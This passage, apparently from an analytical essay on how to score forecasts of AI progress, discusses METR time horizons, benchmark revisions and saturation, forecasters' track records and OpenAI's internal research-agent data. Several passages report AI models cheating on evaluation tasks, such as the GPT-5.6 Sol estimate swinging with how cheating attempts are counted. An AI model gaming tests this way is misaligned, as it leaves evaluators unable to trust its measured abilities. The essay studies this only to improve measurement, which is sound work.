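For later years, the experts seem to expect a sharp slowdown. Their median date for 80% success on eight-hour tasks was 2030, while the superforecasters' was 2028. Going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours during 2030 would be only 1.2 doublings in three to four years. The 207-day trend reaches eight hours in September 2027. Medians of many people's forecasts don't have to fit together exactly, but the slowdown implied by the experts' medians is large enough that METR's results could refute it within a year or two.

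The panel's forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro, a coding benchmark, proved wrong even sooner. In late 2025 the median expert predicted a best score of 14% on its hard problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after that round closed.

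The experts' forecast was clearly too low, but the score is weak evidence about how far they had underestimated AI's coding ability. The apparent five years of progress in a few weeks is based on a set of only 15 problems, as a commenter pointed out. GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models had already solved three between them. With five successes in 15, a 95% confidence interval for the underlying success rate runs from about 12% to 62%. The question also counts the highest score on any set of problems, so one easy set can raise the answer permanently.

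### Ten tasks and 69 predictions

Ajeya Cotra's predictions for 2026 cover work that no benchmark measures. In January, on her blog Planned Obsolescence, she named five tasks that she was about 80% sure AI could do by the end of the year and five harder ones that she was about 80% sure it could not. She scored them as of 13 August in a later post there (2026).

| Area | 80% task | August verdict | 20% task | August verdict |
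|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | Play Pokémon like a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video | Close | Make a festival-quality short film | Not done |
| Game design | Make a simple two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text game | Not done |
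| Mathematics | Solve the hardest 2026 Olympiad problem | Done | Write a paper for a top journal | Ambiguous |

Cotra attached probabilities to her forecasts, so we can score them. If the visual novel counts as a success and the unclear, close and ambiguous cases count as failures, her mean Brier score is 0.16, which is what a calibrated forecaster would expect from these probabilities. If every 80% task and the journal paper end up counting as successes, her score is 0.10. Forecasting 50% for every task would score 0.25, so she has been able to tell easier tasks from harder ones.

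Cotra concludes that AI is reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she predicted. Her conclusion depends on how early in the year the successes came, which she hadn't forecast. The yes-or-no results can't support it, because even if all five tasks she gave an 80% chance succeed by December, a calibrated forecaster would see that happen 33% of the time. She also notes that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI too.

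Some of the verdicts took a lot of judgement. Cotra delegated much of the scoring to two AI models, Fable and Sol, which gave different verdicts on the birthday party. In mathematics, AI had settled more than a dozen open questions, and Cotra thought the prediction had been beaten "in spirit", but several people doubted that AI could write up the work unaided. Only the August version of the Slay the Spire task limits the human player to 50 hours of practice, a difference in wording that could have changed the verdict but didn't.

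The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, has a longer record. It makes about ten predictions a year and grades them in the next edition. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The hit rate is 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits.

Without probabilities, we can't tell whether 48% is good. If the report's forecasters had thought each prediction had a 30% chance, they would have expected about 21 hits, and the actual 33 would show that they were much too cautious. If they had thought each had a 70% chance, they would have expected about 48 hits, and the same 33 would show that they were much too confident.

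A rival model is just as necessary. Someone who bet against every prediction would have been right 36 times out of 69 if partial hits count as failures, a better rate than the report's. The report objects that predicting nothing unusual would "score well and say nothing", which is a fair point because many of its predictions concern unlikely events. But measuring how unlikely they were requires a rival forecast. Suppose the report had given every prediction a 50% chance. If the questions were independent, the results would favour it by about 600,000 to 1 over a rival that gave each prediction 20%, but would favour neither side if the rival also gave 50%.

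The State of AI Report grades its own predictions and publishes a reason for each verdict, so readers can check how strict the grading is. It predicted that a Chinese company would overtake American ones on a major leaderboard, and counts this as a hit because Kimi K3 reached first place on a web development leaderboard, though it adds that this was not overall supremacy. A stricter grader might have called it a partial hit. The ten predictions from 2025 produced two hits and five partial hits, so counting each partial hit as half a hit raises that year's success rate from 20% to 45%.

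Many of the missed predictions came true after their deadlines. In 2023, for example, the report predicted that someone would spend over $1 billion training a single model within a year, but this took longer. If the report had given probabilities for several dates, its near misses would have earned some credit without anyone having to decide afterwards how much.

### Choosing the winners afterwards

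Some of the forecasters at the top of any large leaderboard are there by luck, so a high rank alone is not enough reason to adopt someone's views about AI. In the AI Digest survey, Cotra came third out of 413, and three members of the AI Futures Project who shared their names, including two who co-wrote AI 2027, came 10th, 16th and 41st. These are good results, but if all 413 people were equally skilled and their scores differed only by chance, the winner would be about three standard deviations above the average. If scores in consecutive years had a correlation of 0.3, we would expect a winner at that level to be only 0.9 standard deviations above average the next year.

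Rankings in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest for human and AI forecasters, can change sharply between seasons. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that two humans and two AI systems from the spring 2026 top ten were in the top ten again partway through the summer, which suggests real skill. But a system from the company Preseen had fallen from third in spring to about 40th.

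A forecaster can also rank high despite missing an important question. Cotra predicted AI revenue of $17 billion, which was not much better than the median forecast, but most of her competitors missed by a similar amount.

Selecting forecasters by their accuracy causes a further problem when one surprise affects many questions. After GPT-5.2's result, the Forecasting Research Institute said it looked forward to identifying the most accurate forecasters on similar questions and seeing what they believed about other topics. When progress is faster than almost everyone expected, the most accurate forecasters will mostly be people who give high numbers for everything about AI, so their other forecasts will be high too, whether or not they are skilled. A fairer method is to pick the forecasters now and score them on questions that have not yet resolved, preferably including some on which rapid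 progress would be the wrong answer.

### From general questions to AI

Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on subjects other than AI. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) describes them as the best 1.5% of a self-selected group, and notes that tournament questions are narrow and have clear answers, such as who will win an election. The four AI results in the 2022 tournament suggest that their skill may not fully carry over to AI.

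AI forecasting systems offer another test, because some now have strong records on general questions. Astral Codex Ten claims that the best equal or beat top humans on such questions. However, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) reports that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecaster median on a preliminary leaderboard in March, but only one still did in April, after more questions had resolved. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but it is right that a few weeks' lead can be noise.

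Even if the claim is correct, it may not apply to forecasts about AI. Astral Codex Ten calls AI progress a "forecasting anomaly" that top human forecasters and AI systems have underestimated every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. These problems are among the most famous open problems in mathematics.

Some experts quoted there think these errors share a single cause. AI capabilities tend to rise together, so one underestimate of progress between 2022 and 2026 could produce many wrong forecasts, and forecasters may do better in future. Others suspect that the usual method, starting from historical frequencies and adjusting slightly, works badly for AI. The first explanation is reasonable for misses within a single year but weaker for misses in successive years, because forecasters could see the earlier results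 and raise their next forecasts.

Forecasters also differ in whether they underestimate AI progress. The AI Digest respondents, most of whom expected human-level AI fairly soon, overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified and were almost exactly right on two other benchmarks. AI 2027 predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred.

### From one year to twenty

Someone can forecast next year's AI well and still be wrong about 2045. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* suggests that forecasters may even learn the wrong lesson from practicing on short-term questions. "Things will change more slowly than you think" is good advice for most one-year forecasts but may be bad for twenty-year ones, and forecasters rarely learn from long-term forecasts because those take so long to resolve.

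There is little direct evidence of skill at long-range forecasting. Philip Tetlock, whose research produced the idea of superforecasters, wrote in 2015 that there was no evidence that anyone could forecast politics or economics ten years ahead beyond the obvious. In his earlier research, experts' accuracy had declined towards chance by about five years ahead. A 2023 study of slow-moving political variables found a Brier score of 0.07, where 0 is perfect, for forecasts made 25 years ahead. That score shows long-range skill only if it beats the score of a rival who gives the same base rate for every event. If only 8% of the events happened, someone who said 8% every time would also score about 0.07.

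In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved short-run questions and their estimates of various risks by 2100, including risks from AI. This was a weak test, because only some of the questions concerned AI and noise in the accuracy scores would hide a modest correlation. Still, the tournament provides no evidence that better forecasters take a particular side on AI risk.

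Forecasters with good short-run records also disagree with each other. Samotsvety, a successful forecasting group, is relatively confident that AI will transform society, while the superforecasters in the institute's tournament were more doubtful. The institute's adversarial collaboration barely narrowed such disagreements.

More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A yes would be strong evidence against slow timelines, favouring the experts by 9 to 1, but a no would barely support them, favouring the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1.

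### From benchmarks to effects on the world

Karger and Kuusela (2026) found that experts disagree about AI's economic effects mostly because they have different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they have different beliefs about how soon it will arrive. Even a perfect record of forecasting benchmark results would give no direct evidence about those effects.

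The AI Digest survey suggests that skill at forecasting benchmark scores doesn't automatically carry over to forecasting AI's effects on the world. The same respondents who were roughly right about benchmark scores expected about half the actual revenue and more than three times the actual public concern. Because these errors ran in opposite directions, they don't fit the claim that AI's effects arrive more slowly than its benchmark scores. Epoch AI suggests that respondents had less good data to extrapolate from for real-world effects than for benchmarks.

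They also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its own models. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. These medians have a mean Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by forecasting 50% each time.

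In 2025, after OpenAI changed its framework for rating risks, AI Digest announced that the weapons question would have no clear answer, but the final results list it as a yes. The respondents' mean Brier score on the other two questions is 0.14, so the decision to count the weapons question changed their record from fairly good to no better than guessing.

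## When the measure changes, runs out or misses the claim

One of AI Digest's questions about risk, on whether OpenAI's rating for persuasion would rise, had no answer because OpenAI removed the category and nobody had written a rule for that case. Epoch AI reports that the median forecast gave a rise a 40% probability. The organisers could have resolved the question as "no" because the rating never rose. The median forecast would then have had a Brier score of 0.16 on this question and an average of 0.23 on all the risk ratings, making it slightly better than a constant forecast of 50% instead of slightly worse.

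Forecasters may learn little from a test, even with exact numbers and a good rival model, if the measure they chose changes, reaches its limit or has too little to do with the claim in dispute.

### When the evaluator revises its numbers

METR changed its time-horizon measure twice in early 2026. On 29 January it moved to a larger set of tasks, with 31 estimated to take humans eight hours or more, up from 14. It altered or removed tasks that had confusing descriptions or faulty scoring, or that AI models could easily pass by cheating. It also switched to different software for running the tests. When METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, GPT-5's rose by 0.4 doublings, though the model had not changed.

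A forecaster who takes the starting value from the old tasks and the outcome from the new ones will mistake the gain from switching tasks for progress. If horizons really double every 207 days, the mixed data would show a doubling time of about 110 days over three months and about 170 days over a year.

The second change came on 3 March, when METR corrected its curve fitting. The old method penalized steep curves, so all the fitted curves were slightly too shallow. For strong models, this made the 50% horizon too long and the 80% horizon too short. The correction lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20% but generally raised 80% horizons, so the values used to score two forecasts about the same model could move in opposite directions.

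Revisions can also reverse the answer to a yes-or-no question. "Will METR report a horizon above 13 hours for Claude Opus 4.6?" resolves yes on the figure METR first published and no on the revised one.

Nobody can change first-published values afterwards, so a question that uses them closes on a known day. Revised values are usually closer to the truth, but forecasters have to specify which revision counts, or the losing side can wait for another. Using the value posted after a fixed delay is a reasonable compromise. METR corrected the Opus 4.6 figure eleven days after publishing it, so a rule that took the value on METR's page after thirty days would have included the correction.

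In a dispute about growth, the starting value and the outcome should come from the same version of the measure. The two sides can arrange this by forecasting growth from a named model. If METR re-estimates that model, both sides multiply their forecasts by the ratio of its new value to its old one. This only partly corrects for a revision, because revisions don't affect all models equally. The March correction lowered the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 by 8% but the estimate for Opus 4.6 by 17%, so rescaling from Opus 4.5 would have removed a little under half of the shift in Opus 4.6's estimate.

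Old starting values, such as the revenue figure in the AI Digest survey, cause similar trouble. The organisers also updated some benchmark figures several weeks after the survey opened. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, for instance, rose from 55% to 71.7% with OpenAI's o3. Epoch AI found that some respondents still reasoned from 55%, so two people who expected the same improvement could have given different forecasts. If forecasters write down the starting value they used, a grader can tell whether an error came from that value or from the growth rate they expected.

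### When results pass the end of the scale

To locate a model's 50% horizon, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails. No task in its January set was longer than 30 hours, and within weeks METR called the set nearly saturated. Cotra, who works at METR, counted 19 software tasks estimated to take more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

With so few failures on long tasks, results on short tasks can affect the estimate in surprising ways. When METR changed the Opus 4.6 data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record was now strictly better. The original curve was shallower because it had to fit a few failures on easy tasks, so it fell to 50% at a longer task length.

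The lengths of the longest tasks are also uncertain, since many are estimates. METR's analysis suggests that 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. When estimates are noisy, the longest are more likely to be too long, which probably inflates the best models' horizons and favours whoever forecast faster growth. Lee concluded in April that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

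Cotra's forecasts of METR's time horizon for the end of 2026 show how a measurement ceiling weakens a test. In January her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. In March she guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours, if METR could measure it. If METR can report only "at least 16 hours", the January forecast gave that result a probability of a little over three-quarters, and the March forecast gave it at most 100%. The likelihood ratio is then at most about 1.3 to 1, even though the March figure is more than four times the January median.

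Adding longer tasks helps, but there may not be many suitable ones. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as one-hour tasks, because people could easily divide them up. Cotra points out that most software projects lasting months can also be divided, at least partly, so there may be few tasks that take a year in the way that fixing a simple bug takes an hour. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks, but its title ends with the warning that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

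Cheating can make a measurement just as uncertain. In June 2026, METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how METR counted attempts in which the model cheated. An evaluator can count such an attempt as a failure, count it as a success because it passed the test, or leave it out.

Suppose two people had agreed in January to settle their dispute using METR's measurement of the first OpenAI model it evaluated after 1 June. Starting from Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes, a doubling time of 207 days would have given 10.9 hours for 26 June, the date of METR's evaluation, and a doubling time of 89 days would have given 28.2 hours. In the table, both sides' forecasts have an assumed standard deviation of 0.75 for the natural logarithm of the horizon.

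| Estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol | Error of 207-day line (doublings) | Error of 89-day line (doublings) | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.3 hours | 0.05 | 1.3 | 2.1 to 1 for the slower line |
| 71 hours | 2.7 | 1.3 | 11 to 1 for the faster line |
| Over 270 hours | at least 4.6 | at least 3.3 | about 140 to 1 for the faster line |

The slower line is almost exactly right on the lowest estimate but scores far worse than the faster line on the others. The faster line also does poorly in the last row, since it implied only about a 0.1% chance of anything above 270 hours.

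A question about the longest horizon on record would have been safer. Claude Mythos Preview already had a horizon of 16 hours or more, so the lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol would have left the record unchanged, and the evidence would have favored the faster line by about 2.5 to 1. The two sides could also have agreed to count confirmed cheating as failure, the natural choice if they are arguing about useful work. METR's reviewers already check suspicious attempts by hand. But METR says it publishes horizons only when it can stand behind them, and a question that named its results page as the only source would still have been unresolved at the start of September.

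### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

Benchmarks can also reach their limit well below 100%. The best score on SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025 fell short of the AI Digest respondents' median forecast, but Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems explained the difference. It cited estimates of a 5–10% error rate and noted that the models it had run had together solved 87% of the problems.

OpenAI found more errors in an audit it released in February 2026. It examined 138 of the 500 problems, all of which models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved everything correctly might score only about 84%. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. It concluded that the benchmark was no longer useful for measuring coding ability, and in September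 Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed".

Given the audit, faulty tests may explain part of the miss in both earlier forecasts, because the survey's 88% and AI 2027's 85% were above what a perfect programmer might have scored. The tests can't explain all of AI 2027's miss, because the actual score in mid-2025 was 74.5%, well below even the lower limit for a perfect programmer. There is also no simple way to correct the scores, because faulty tests make them too low, problems seen in training make them too high, and the size of each effect can differ from model to model.

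Forecasters can look for faulty tests before choosing a threshold. If different models keep failing the same problems, someone should check those problems by hand. The faulty tests would have affected a question about when scores pass 70% much less than one about whether they reach 90%.

### Research tasks inside OpenAI

Even a stable measure on which scores are still far from the maximum can miss the claim people care about. In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), Naam argues that this has happened with time horizons. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, had used Anthropic's internal capability index to estimate that the most powerful models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. AI 2027's published curve implied tasks of several months by now. Naam compares such projections with data on AI agents doing real research at OpenAI and Google.

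On Naam's reading, agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of only about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He had already raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. An estimate of this 80% horizon based on METR's chart and the Epoch Capabilities Index is 33 times OpenAI's figure, and AI 2027's estimate is more than 100 times OpenAI's figure. Naam adds that the gap is widening because OpenAI's figure is growing slowly.

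The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives agents' estimated success rates by task length. From March to October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

We can roughly estimate the time horizon from those four percentages by treating the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoints of their ranges on a logarithmic scale, and fitting METR's formula to each month.

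| | March | October | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 1.4 |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 0.4 |

Over those seven months, METR's long-run doubling time of 207 days gives 1.0 doublings, and the faster 89-day one gives 2.4. The 50% horizon grew faster than the long-run trend but much more slowly than the 89-day one, while the 80% horizon barely grew. The 80% figures are shaky because they extrapolate from tasks of several hours to tasks of a few minutes, and the match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck. Still, the calculation suggests that agents at OpenAI got much better at long tasks without becoming reliable, so Naam's finding of slow growth depends on the success rate used.

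Part of the gap in levels comes from how METR measures human time. It mostly times skilled contractors who are new to the task, and Naam notes that an expert in the field may be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the project, correcting for this could reduce the gap from a factor of 33 to a little over three. Reanalyses of METR's data also differ on whether its 80% horizons are too long or too short.

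Success also means different things in the two sets of data. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* cites METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real ones. Software scores METR's tasks, they involve no other people or agents, few require careful use of limited resources, and few punish mistakes. METR has found that AI agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports that finished-looking work at OpenAI can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct. METR's November tests fit this pattern too, as models did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America.

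These differences support Naam's claim that METR's horizons overstate what AI can do unaided in a real workplace. Witkin goes further and argues that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. That seems too strong, because success on OpenAI's longer tasks at least doubled between March and October, when METR's chart would also have led us to expect large gains.

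Changes in the mix of tasks make growth harder to interpret. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Suppose monitoring grew from 20% to 60% of all tasks and writing such code made up the rest. Overall success would rise from 36% to 57% with no improvement in the agents. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the rise. The success rate could also understate the agents' improvement if researchers hand over harder work as they come to trust them.

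Human involvement matters even more. OpenAI's November figures cover tasks that agents complete on their own. In its September edition, OpenAI said its systems could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Both can be true, because an agent that needs one correction halfway through a long task has not completed it alone but may still have saved someone a day's work. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power.

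For the same reason, slow growth in the work AI does unaided doesn't rule out faster AI research. In METR's study of Anthropic, as thezvi quotes it, staff said AI helped mainly by assisting people rather than by working fully autonomously, yet METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the company's acceleration. But Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

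Naam's evidence is strong against the claim that a 30-hour horizon means AI can do 30 hours of real research unsupervised. It is weaker against AI 2027's forecast, which was for METR-style tasks. As Naam acknowledges, AI 2027 had also warned of a gap between such tasks and real work. Forecasting OpenAI's figures would be a more direct test of claims about real research. For example, if the log-odds of success on four-to-eight-hour tasks keep rising at the same rate, success will reach 66% in May 2027. At half that rate, it will reach 51%. OpenAI changed its methods between the two editions, so the forecast should specify the November method.

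### Rules to agree on beforehand

Asking about a higher success rate can keep a question within a measure's range. When Mythos Preview's 50% horizon reached METR's 16-hour limit, its 80% horizon was three to four hours. The 80% horizon could have doubled about two more times before reaching the limit, which would take six to seven months at one doubling every 89 days. However, estimates at higher success rates depend more on the choice of curve. For Opus 4.6, estimates from METR's reasonable alternative curves differed by a factor of about two at 80% success and 1.5 at 50%.

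The two sides need to test a fallback source before they start. Suppose they agree to use the Epoch Capabilities Index if METR publishes nothing, with five points counting as one doubling of the 80% horizon. The 207-day trend then predicts a rise of about 9 points in a year, and the 89-day trend about 21. But the index has recently been rising by 14 points a year, about halfway between them. If it continued at that rate, the result would favour neither side.

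Using several measures protects against a fault in any one of them, as long as the forecasters agree beforehand what a split result would mean. If METR's horizons follow the faster trend while unaided success at OpenAI hardly rises, that should count in favour of Naam's view that benchmarks overstate progress on real work. Without that agreement, each side can dismiss the measure that went against it.

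Voiding a question can favour one side. The earlier forecasts for the end of 2026 were 20.5 hours on the slower trend and 122 hours on the faster one, again with a standard deviation of 0.75. Suppose the limit is still 16 hours and the sides void any result above it. If the faster trend is right, they will void the question more than 99% of the time, and the few results that count will all favour the slower trend, so the faster side cannot win.

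It is fairer to score a result above the limit by the probability each side gave it. Such a result would favour the faster trend by about 1.6 to 1, which is weak evidence, but a result below the limit would favour the slower trend by about 110 to 1. The question should be void only for reasons unrelated to how fast AI is improving, for example if METR loses its funding and stops publishing time horizons.
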